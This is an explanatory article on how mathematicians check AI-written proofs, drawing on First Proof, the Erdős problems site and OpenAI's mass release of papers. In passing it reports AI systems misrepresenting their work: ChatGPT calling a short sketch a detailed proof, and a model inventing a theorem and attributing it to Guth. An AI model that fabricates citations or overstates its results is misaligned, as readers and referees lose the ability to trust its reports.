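| Is a gap routine to fill? | Somebody fills it and records how long it took |
| Should poor style or missing credit lower the verdict? | A rule that the organisers set before anyone reads the proofs |

A counterexample can immediately settle a dispute about a false step. In First Proof's first batch, AI answers to Shmuel Weinberger's question relied on a lemma about fixed points, the points that a map doesn't move. Abouzaid and colleagues print Weinberger's counterexample, a map that shifts every point on the number line by the same amount. This map has no fixed points, but a quantity called the Lefschetz number, as the AI answers defined it, is −1, which contradicts the lemma.

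Referees can agree that a proof is correct but disagree about its style, and no counterexample can settle that disagreement. Both referees of submission 1A in the second batch thought its mathematics was correct. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, one asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The solution's description of its own strategy was "at best misleading", but the other referee still called the solution essentially flawless because no step of the proof depended on that description. The editors chose minor revisions.

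Referees may also read the question differently. Weinberger asked about groups that specialists usually assume are linear (their elements can be written as matrices), but he didn't state this condition. One correct answer used a theorem that requires it, so a referee who took the question literally could have called that step false. The person who posed the problem can settle such a dispute by briefly clarifying what the question meant. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that an AI checker can raise the same false objection. Its researchers therefore added the condition to another answer before testing whether their checker could find the real error in it.

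Mathematicians disagree about elementary human-written arguments too. In the 2013 study by Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock, 109 research-active mathematicians judged whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians were. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds.

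The mathematics was elementary, so a lack of specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A study of one argument can't show how often referees disagree, but it suggests that discussion may not lead them to agree, even when they all know exactly what the objection is.

### Ten questions and no assigned referees

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof's first batch of ten questions, with encrypted copies of their own answers. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system, and the organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts. The organisers released the answers just before midnight, Pacific time, on 13 February. They had set no grading scheme and assigned no referees, so mathematicians discussed the attempts in a public forum on the chat platform Zulip.

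The organisers had also tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, with one prompt that allowed web searches and one that discouraged them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that these public models produced correct proofs only for Problems 9 and 10, and that a nearly identical proof for Problem 9 already existed.

The total of two depends partly on how large a gap a grader accepts. Andrew Blumberg found that the best answers to Problem 5 stated the right theorem but sketched or slightly garbled some details of the proof. Mohammed Abouzaid thought the errors in the best answers to Problem 8 could be repaired, but only with "significant computations". A more lenient grader might have passed the answers to Problem 5, and perhaps those to Problem 8.

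Problem 1 shows how a true claim can lack justification. Its author, Martin Hairer, had once posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. ChatGPT quoted this note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. The note was real and written by an expert, but Hairer pointed out that mathematicians don't accept a result based on a rough sketch in an unpublished note.

Lauren Williams had to decide whether some answers to Problem 3 obeyed the question's rules. She had asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and had ruled out processes defined by the formula for that distribution. The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm produces such a process for any distribution, but it uses the forbidden formula. Some answers used the algorithm with an equivalent formula instead. Williams considered these only a slight variant of the trivial solution. A referee who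 applied the rule literally might have disagreed, although the mathematics was not in doubt.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and shared its attempts a minute after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five, for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had withdrawn its claim to Problem 2 after reading the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Several other attempts were still under review.

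OpenAI did not say which step of its Problem 2 attempt was wrong. Paul Nelson, who posed the problem, identified the wrong step in the best attempt by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The model correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero, then looked for a function that would make the integrand constant. Nelson saw that this could not work even in the simplest case, where the integral is a Gauss sum, because the terms of such a sum usually differ. An earlier claim therefore had to be too strong, and he looked for the first one that was. Other referees can use this method when they know that a strategy fails but haven't yet found the false step.

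Google DeepMind entered its agent Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, describe two versions, A and B, which used different Gemini models. DeepMind emailed their answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline and published them on 18 February. It claimed to have solved six problems, counting each problem that at least one version answered correctly.

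| Problem | Best public-model answer, as its author described it | OpenAI's view on 20 February | Aletheia, according to DeepMind's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cited a sketch as a proof | No claim | No answer |
| 2 | Wrong at the key step | Claim withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | Trivial | No claim | No answer |
| 4 | Wrong | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5 | Right theorem, partly sketched proof | Probably correct | Correct |
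| 6 | No proof | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7 | Wrong | No claim | Correct |
| 8 | Repairable with much work | No claim | Correct according to five of seven |
| 9 | Essentially correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

If every remaining claim is right, the two companies' systems solved eight of the ten problems between them. The companies' claims overlap only on Problems 5, 9 and 10. Each company collected its own expert opinions, and some of DeepMind's experts were partly affiliated with Google. First Proof did not grade the attempts, so these are the companies' estimates rather than a panel's verdicts.

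Participants also disagreed about what counts as an AI's own work. Under First Proof's rules, an AI system should not rely on people for any mathematical idea. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. DeepMind's staff did not intervene while Aletheia worked, but used their expertise to choose a preferred answer for each problem. In Scientific American, Williams asked how anyone could judge the human and AI shares of a proof once people had taken part. A complete transcript would help answer that question, but the answer doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

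### Three reversals in nine verdicts

Feng and colleagues published the verdicts that DeepMind had emailed on 13 February beside its later ones. By the deadline, the team had judged nine answers from Aletheia A and B. It later reversed three of these verdicts:

| Answer | 13 February | Later verdict | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A, Problem 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Three experts had accepted it after a quick look, but closer reading exposed gaps |
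| Aletheia A, Problem 10 | Incorrect | Correct | The lead author had misunderstood an expert's opinion |
| Aletheia B, Problem 7 | Probably incorrect | Correct | The answer had arrived late, and the team had too little expertise to check it |

The team had guessed that the solution to Problem 7 was wrong because, in its experience, solutions that complex usually were. That was a reasonable basis for deciding what to read first, but "not yet checked" would have been a more accurate entry. Three experts later agreed that the proof was correct.

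The Problem 8 reversal is more worrying for anyone who relies on a unanimous panel. All three experts had read the answer quickly and accepted it, evidently missing the same weaknesses. At least one later said that it was sketchy in important places and had gaps, "arguably errors". Another thought it fell slightly short of correct.

Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7 was wrong from the start. It relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number calculated from the pieces that make up a space. Under this rule, a space that covers another twice has twice the other's Euler characteristic. For example, a sphere covers a surface called the projective plane twice, and their Euler characteristics are 2 and 1. But the rule can fail for spaces with infinitely many pieces, and Weinberger describes a case where one space covers another twice but both have Euler characteristic 1. Aletheia A had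 not shown that its space met the conditions under which the rule holds.

An AI check had failed to remove this error. DeepMind prompted Gemini to label every answer correct, wrong or fixable, and to rewrite the fixable ones. Gemini labelled Aletheia A's answers to Problems 5 and 7 fixable and rewrote both. Experts accepted the new answer to Problem 5, but the new answer to Problem 7 still had its fatal flaw.

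### Seven readers of one proof

The experts never agreed about Aletheia B's answer to Problem 8. The problem asks whether one can always smooth out a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces. Aletheia B rounded off the corners, extended the rounding along the edges, then shrank all the changes to recover the original surface. Three outside specialists judged the proof correct before the deadline. After a mathematician at Google expressed reservations, the team asked for more opinions, ending up with these seven:

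| Readers | Correct | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the field | 3 | 1 |
| Mathematicians from neighbouring fields | 2 | 1 |

None of the seven said the argument contained an error. Most found parts of the last two steps vague, and they agreed that the proof needed revisions before publication. One of the critics called the extension along the edges "the shakiest part". An expert who summarised the argument called its explanation of another point, in the final step, "sketchy to say the least".

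Feng and colleagues concluded that the seven disagreed only about DeepMind's standard for a correct proof, which was "publishable after minor revisions, within the established range of the peer review process". That range is wide, so the standard could not settle a borderline case. Weber had similarly seen eight mathematicians notice the same missing theorem in a student's argument but disagree about whether the argument was valid.

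Writing out the two vague steps in full would have been the best way to settle the dispute. If a specialist could do this in an afternoon and nobody needed to check the result, the proof would need only minor revisions under the test First Proof adopted in June. Abouzaid's comments on the public models' answers suggest it might take longer, since those answers had problems at the same transition from corners to edges. But Aletheia B's argument was different, so his comments may not apply to it. The paper reports the experts' opinions about the missing detail but doesn't include a completed proof.

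A smaller panel could easily have missed the disagreement. If we pick two of the seven experts at random, the chance that both accept the proof is 10/21, or about 48%. With three experts, the chance is 10/35, or 29%, that all accept it and 86% that a majority does. DeepMind asked for more opinions only when its experts felt less confident, so most of the other answers had two to four readers, and unanimous verdicts on those answers are weaker evidence than they look. The verdicts on Problem 10, where only two experts read each answer, have some further support because Tamara Kolda, who posed the problem, had independently found a public model's answer to be correct.

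### When a proof needs somebody else's work

The hardest decisions in First Proof's second batch were about proofs with a plausible strategy but a large gap. Submissions 8A, 10A and 10C all failed, but each was missing something different.

8A supported a claim with a false citation. Its referees believed the claim but could not quickly prove it, so they hesitated between rejection and major revisions. Their belief was a good reason to keep thinking about the proof, but it could not replace the missing argument, and the editors rejected 8A.

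Submission 8B, on the same problem, also had major gaps or incomprehensible explanations in two lemmas, but both of its referees recommended major revisions. They thought an expert could perhaps complete the proof with substantial effort, which is close to what the referees of 8A thought about the missing fact. On its rating scale, First Proof reserved rejection for strategies that were "not clearly salvageable", which may explain the different verdicts. Nobody knew for certain that 8A's fact was true, so rejection was defensible, but if somebody proves it, 8A's largest gap disappears. With a verdict such as "reject unless the claim about equation (1) is proved", a later reader would know exactly what to look for.

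All three referees recommended major revisions for 10C, although one placed it "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection". 10C lacked proofs of two central lemmas, 3.1 and 3.2. It was still in a better position than 8A because that referee knew that the approach works, though making it work would take many more arguments.

Both recommendations on record for 10A were for major revisions. One referee estimated that a rewrite would take an expert two days to a week, and added that only a few specialists could understand the proof as it stood. The other named specific faults, including unjustified calculations and a definition that left out a necessary structure.

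The people who wrote the problem estimated that a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the field would need two or three weeks to find a proof and write it up in full. An expert who spent a week repairing 10A might therefore save little time compared with writing a new proof. Both figures are guesses, and they describe people with different levels of experience, so the expert's actual repair time would be better evidence.

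### What helps, and what it costs

The easiest useful procedure is to name the gap in writing. The referee should give the exact step, say whether it is false or unjustified, and state what would repair it. This takes a few minutes if the referee has already found the gap. A written reason would probably have exposed the misunderstanding about Aletheia A's answer to Problem 10. Finding the gap can take much longer. Abouzaid knew that the public models' answers to Problem 8 had to contain a gap, because they put the area around each corner and edge into a standard position without discussing whether these choices were compatible. He still had to read carefully to find the false claim about non-overlapping regions in one of the answers.

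The panel can then ask for a repair or a counterexample. A counterexample may take one line, as Weinberger's did, but a repair can take days. The referees of 8A spent a lot of time on a repair without finishing it. It is sensible to agree on a time limit and record what was tried. The AI system can attempt the repair with less human effort, but somebody then has to referee the new text, and Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7 shows that a rewritten proof can keep its fatal flaw.

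In a benchmark, asking for a repair may also change what the test measures. Feng and colleagues thought a system might remain autonomous after a referee asked it to clarify a technical point. But they noted that it takes an expert to know which points to ask about, and they decided not to ask Aletheia any questions. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ask as many questions as necessary.

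Adding a specialist helps most when the referees lack knowledge, as with Aletheia B's answer to Problem 7, and less when they disagree about how much detail a proof needs. Seven readers would spend about 35 hours on one proof at five hours each, the estimated average for First Proof's second batch. For Problem 8, it might have been better for one specialist to spend some of that time writing out the disputed steps.

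Publishing the referees' reports lets other mathematicians test the objections and notice when a verdict no longer holds. It takes extra work, since the referees have to explain their reasons to strangers, and it can weaken their anonymity. The organisers also have to leave their mistakes visible, as DeepMind did when it printed its 13 February verdicts unchanged, with a reason for each reversal. OpenAI also withdrew Problem 2 publicly, but its announcement didn't identify the false step, so other mathematicians can't tell from it whether the rest of the argument is worth repairing.

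## Checking in public: problem sites, forums and shared records

No organiser chooses readers for most of the AI-written proofs of Erdős problems. Somebody posts a claim on Thomas Bloom's website, and anyone who is interested can check it. A claim usually goes through four steps:

1. Somebody posts a proof, or a link to one, in the comments on the problem's page.
2. Volunteers look for errors, ask what the problem means and search for earlier solutions.
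3. The person who posted the claim defends, repairs or withdraws it.
4. If the participants agree that the proof settles the problem, Bloom changes the problem's status.

There is no deadline or rating scale, and nobody has to read anything.

### The Erdős problems website

Bloom, who works at the University of Manchester, started the list in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. Erdős had scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers and sometimes worded them ambiguously, so Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version of each. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because somebody had found or verified an old proof. Bloom then added comments to the site. By early August 2026 it listed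 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

One early exchange, in November 2025, didn't involve AI. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted partial progress on Problem 1102, about sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. Terence Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw. After several quick comments between them, Tao wrote, "I see how your argument works now. Nice!" Van Doorn could answer the objection because he had devised the argument himself.

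People who post AI-written proofs often can't check them. Liam Price, who has helped to solve several Erdős problems with chatbots, says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results. He gives each answer to a fresh chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. His friend Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then helps him find mathematicians willing to read it.

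A problem's final status can be more specific than "open" or "solved". Huschenbeth (2026) explains in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the site colours open problems red and solved ones green, but red also covers "verifiable" and "falsifiable" problems, which a finite example could prove or refute. Other labels include "decidable" and "independent". Huschenbeth was asking which labels should count as open in a project that states open problems in Lean, and he assumed that the project would rely on a public data file of the statuses. A mistaken status can therefore spread to projects whose members never read the discussion behind it.

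### What the wiki counts

Tao set up a separate public wiki that records what AI systems have contributed to Erdős problems. When Jiang and colleagues counted its entries on 4 September 2026, it already carried a notice that updates had stopped and that its latest data were from 30 June.

| Category | Problems | Entries | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | Little human involvement, and no comparable literature found |
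| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | Little human involvement, but somebody found comparable literature afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | Little human involvement, starting from known literature |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | An AI-assisted search for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | A translation of a proof or result into a formal language |
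| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | Help with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | Help with calculations |

One problem can appear in several categories, so adding up the second column would count some problems more than once. An entry doesn't mean that AI solved the problem. Jiang and colleagues warn that the wiki mixes full and partial solutions with incorrect and unverified ones, and that its editors did not include every attempt.

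In the first two categories, somebody later found comparable literature for 25 of the 86 entries (29%), which gives some idea of how often an apparently new result has a precedent. This share will rise as people find more old papers, unless new results arrive faster, but a wiki that nobody updates will not show the change. "Comparable" also covers results that are similar but not identical, so 29% is not the share of exact rediscoveries.

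### Problem 333: a claim that lasted a few hours

In December 2025 Barreto and Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that he and Price believed it was "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that no human had already resolved.

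A few hours later another user pointed out that a 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman had already settled the question. Barreto admitted the mistake on the site and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully when a problem is marked as open. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote. OpenAI had also misread the "open" label in October.

Open checking worked well here because only one of the site's many readers had to know the old paper, and everyone else could confirm the reference without reading the AI's proof. Finding a gap in the proof might have taken much longer, because someone would first have had to work through it. The case is therefore good evidence that a public forum can quickly expose a false claim of novelty, but it is little evidence of how quickly a forum can find a gap.

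### Problem 728: from partial result to accepted solution

Barreto's next well-known claim survived, though not in its first form. Problem 728 is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where the factorial n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.

Without further conditions, the answer is trivial. If a = n, the gap is b and the two products are identical, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. Requiring a and b to be at most a fixed fraction of n, such as two thirds, rules this out. For example, a = 8, b = 6 and n = 12 meet that condition with a gap of 2, and 12! × 2! is exactly 33 times 8! × 6!.

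The history comes mainly from *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) by Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the site's most active commenters.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of the problem | GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument in prose, and Aristotle turned it into Lean |
| Soon afterwards | Participants agreed on the intended reading and called the proof a partial result | People on the forum |
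| 5 January | Barreto asked whether the argument could be upgraded to the intended reading | GPT-5.2 Pro answered that it could |
| 6 January | The upgraded version passed Lean, and Boris Alexeev had it simplified | Aristotle wrote both versions |
| After the second proof | A search found no earlier solution | A participant called KoishiChan |
| By 27 January | A readable version of the simplified proof was available | Sothanaphan and ChatGPT |

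The main objection was to the statement, which Lean could not check. People on the forum decided which reading Erdős had in mind, and the AI systems then repaired the proof in two days.

By the accepted theorem, the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n, even if a and b must stay well below n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The question is then whether the number of ways to choose k objects out of m + k divides the number of ways to choose m objects out of 2m. Kummer's theorem implies that a prime p divides the second number once for each carry when one adds m to itself in base p.

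This can fail, for example, when m = 4 and k = 2, which give the numbers 15 and 70. In base 3, the number 4 is 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 without a carry, so 3 doesn't divide 70. Since 3 divides 15, 15 can't divide 70. To avoid such failures, the proof uses an m between M and 2M that produces many carries for every small prime, and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. When M is large, counting the values of m that fail either condition shows that they don't fill the range, so a suitable m exists.

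ChatGPT wrote much of the readable version, but Sothanaphan says he checked everything by hand, roughly to the standard he would apply to his own journal submission. He also included a table that matches each of the 14 lemmas to the Lean code. The table gives a referee a starting point for comparing the paper with the code, a task that Anders Hansen's team found very time-consuming for the Navier–Stokes proof.

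Tao noticed that the argument gives much larger gaps than the theorem states. Participants also wrote to Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used similar methods. He replied on 11 January that he could obtain a similar result by adding a lemma to his own argument, and that the lemma was identical to one in the AI's proof. He then wrote up the extension. KoishiChan's search had found no solution to the exact problem, but the method was close to existing work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as a minor open one that was solved with known methods.

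Participants also disputed how independently the AI had worked. For a time, people thought the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation. Barreto said it did not, and Tao vouched for the proof's autonomy, which helped settle the matter. Sothanaphan calls the solution fully autonomous, but Tao wrote in a post about the result that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after feedback on its first attempt. He also explained that Erdős had misstated the problem and that the community had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution.

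Tao's wording is more accurate. According to the published account, people told the AI which theorem was worth proving but supplied none of the proof's steps.

### First Proof's community experiment

A complete transcript could have prevented the misunderstanding about Problem 728. First Proof asked for one in the informal experiment it planned for June and July 2026, alongside the graded second batch. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, First Proof would release two problems on 17 June and their solutions a week later, then several more problems in later weeks. Participants would discuss their answers in a public Zulip forum.

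| | Graded benchmark | Community experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Four that First Proof had selected | Any that participants chose |
| Who ran them | First Proof | The participants |
| Evidence of human involvement | First Proof's own controls and logs | A transcript from the participant |
| Verdict on correctness | Two or three referees, then the editors | Public discussion, with no formal verdict |

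The organisers asked participants to submit a complete transcript of their interaction with the AI models with each solution, including full details of human involvement. They also asked for a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies charge for their models.

First Proof said in advance that it would not formally verify autonomy or correctness. A transcript shows what a person typed in one conversation, but it can't rule out other conversations, discarded failed attempts or ideas from a colleague. For the benchmark, First Proof started each system on a fresh cloud computer, restricted incoming connections to the operator and kept the logs, so it could describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed".

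Correctness was probably easier to settle than on the Erdős site, because participants could compare their answers with a human proof after a week. First Proof does not appear to have published the number of participants or a summary of their results. The experiment is a useful model for what to disclose, but it provides no evidence yet about how many people comply or how well a forum grades answers.

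### Which proofs find readers

Well-known problems attract experts. Price obtained a solution to Problem 1196 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro and posted it on Bloom's site. The problem asks about the possible size of primitive sets, collections of whole numbers such as {2, 5, 9, 21} in which no number divides another. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, prominent mathematicians had failed to solve it, and the AI's method seemed completely new for this type of problem. In May 2026 Price and Barreto published a paper on the solution with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other mathematicians.

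An OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof didn't have to wait for volunteer checkers, because OpenAI released it on 20 May with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance and presented a streamlined version. Tim Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended OpenAI's paper to *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

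Long proofs of obscure problems get much less attention. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

A lack of objections to such a paper is stronger evidence that the proof is correct when more people have read it, though a visitor may take the silence for approval regardless. As an invented example, suppose that half of all posted proofs are wrong, that each reader has a 60% chance of finding the error in a wrong proof, and that nobody objects to a correct one. A proof that three people have independently read without objecting then has about a 94% chance of being correct, while one that nobody has read still has a 50% chance, even after a year online.

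A site could make the difference visible by asking readers to record which parts they checked. The Ansätze platform, which Tao helped to develop at UCLA, does something similar for reviews by AI. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* explains that the platform records whether a review found an error, found a gap, was uncertain or never took place. The platform separately records whether a formal proof passed and whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If a lemma is wrong, it also marks the theorems that depend on that lemma. These labels address the right problem, but the tests so far cover only the software, so they don't show whether people use the labels well.

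### Tired volunteers and disputed credit

Open checking depends on people who can stop at any time. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on his own work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Alon was talking about solving problems, but the people who work on a problem are often the best qualified to check other people's proofs of it. If they lose interest, the site loses potential referees as the number of proofs grows. In May 2026, Physics World also identified a shortage of qualified people as a problem.

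Volunteers can still do impressive work when an important claim interests them. Quanta Magazine supports its criticism of Meta's 26 translated textbooks by linking to a public discussion among Lean users. Anyone can check the specific objections there against the code, which is harder when a company only reports that its experts approved a result.

A public record also helps with credit, but it can't settle every dispute. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, points out that experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work. For example, AI systems solved Problems 729 and 401 on 10 and 11 January, within a week of the second proof for Problem 728, and participants then noticed that modified versions of that proof would solve both. A mathematician might credit the AI with one main idea even though a list of solved problems shows three successes.

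The wiki's labels for human involvement are also too broad to show who did what. Jiang and colleagues describe two papers with very different divisions of labour. In one, Ma and Tang used an AI assistant for early exploration, then verified and wrote the final proofs themselves. In the other, Lee and Seo credited key technical steps to an AI agent and later supplied a Lean proof. Van Doorn says that most of the credit for many of his recent papers should go to AI because the ideas were not his, although he makes the proofs simpler, more general and easier to read. Readers learn more from a short statement of who did what than from the word "collaboration", and the people who worked on the proof can write one in a few minutes.

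## Checking hundreds of proofs, or one of a thousand pages

Volunteers on a problem site can check one claim at a time, but OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and announced a single proof of 1,147 pages three weeks later. Nobody could read all of this, so mathematicians had to decide what to check first and what to say about the rest.

The referees for First Proof's second batch together spent about 12 hours of specialist time on each proof. At that rate, the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI did not withdraw would take about 8,600 hours, or 18 two-day meetings of 30 referees. The real figure would be higher, because First Proof limited submissions to 12 pages and OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function has 199. Given that limit, each First Proof referee spent at least about 25 minutes per page. A reader who kept up that pace for 40 hours a week would need 12 weeks to read 1,147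 pages once.

### The release and its first corrections

OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families. The Free Press Journal explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the families, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

Less than 24 hours later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The papers were related, and a single sign error affected all three. None had a Lean proof. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The number of withdrawals was still three on 12 November, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*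 (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. Later reports did not update the number of repairs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi (2026), took the low number of errors as a sign that the model checks its own work well. Many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, he argued, so they would have found a lot more by then if the checking were poor. But the number of corrections also depends on how much people have read:

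corrections = papers × share read closely × share with an error × share of those errors that readers find

Suppose that close readers find 80% of the errors. The 17 papers withdrawn or repaired by 10 October then fit very different error rates:

| Share of the 722 papers read closely | Share of papers with an error |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 5% | 59% |

Nobody has published what share of OpenAI's papers people had read after four days, but it was probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. About 36% of the human papers in Tim Gehrunger's chart had an error of some kind. If OpenAI's papers had errors at the same rate, closely reading only 8% of them would have been enough to produce 17 corrections. This calculation is rough, because readers don't choose papers at random and OpenAI may have found some of the errors itself.

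Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for famous results. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the zeta function paper would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Many people therefore had a reason to look for a mistake in it. The five weeks without another withdrawal are also better evidence than the first four days, but only about the papers that somebody has read.

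Buzzard also found that the Lean code covers less than its size suggests. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems he counted as having Lean code, about 38, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalizations before they were finished. He has no reason to believe that the remaining papers would fail his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

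### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI had known for weeks that the release would be difficult to handle. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. It had approached several outside mathematicians about setting up an advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

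The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements.

The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, then published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It starts by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is advice for labs that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. The group made further requests for papers that nobody yet understands:

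| Request | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Credit related ideas in the literature and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept public |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for only ten |
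| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Supplied Lean code for fewer than half |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | Gave the approximate number attempted |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with independent institutions choosing the projects | Said that it would fund workshops and conferences |

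Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* lists the prompts among the things that OpenAI held back, but Leech and colleagues found them for ten results. At least one is public, because Mowshowitz quotes its instruction to "present a full solution" even to a problem that nobody had solved. Referees should watch for overclaiming after such an instruction. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a similar one before it invented a theorem and attributed it to Larry Guth.

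Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat claims that one agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until outsiders can use the model. He was talking about how the model found the proofs, which doesn't affect whether they are right.

The group's most useful suggestion for referees may be that labs supply a machine-readable file that links each part of the paper to the matching part of the Lean code. Anyone could then list the papers whose main theorem has no formal proof, without opening every paper.

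### Answers without understanding

The wider dispute had begun on 11 September, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. Twenty-five Fields Medalists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, whereas mathematicians use problems to measure how well they understand a subject.

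The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that rushes to announce results leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. If nobody is willing to do this afterwards, the ideas don't become part of mathematics. The medallists also fear that mass-produced answers could remove the problems on which students learn to do research. They see great potential in AI as an aid to understanding, and they don't propose a ban or a specific rule.

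By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. They already accept proofs that rely on computers, and others too long for any one person to fully absorb. He writes that interpreting an AI's proof may take many mathematicians working together, and that this need not be a fault. Gowers publicly explained why he had not signed. A few days later, he and Hairer, who had signed, were both members of the advisory group.

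OpenAI argues that it should continue because mathematics is a fundamental science and new discoveries may have many applications. It agrees that the results need explaining, and has offered money and given outside experts a role. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it seeks no academic credit for its models' discoveries. People who write explanations of the later results will get the credit for those.

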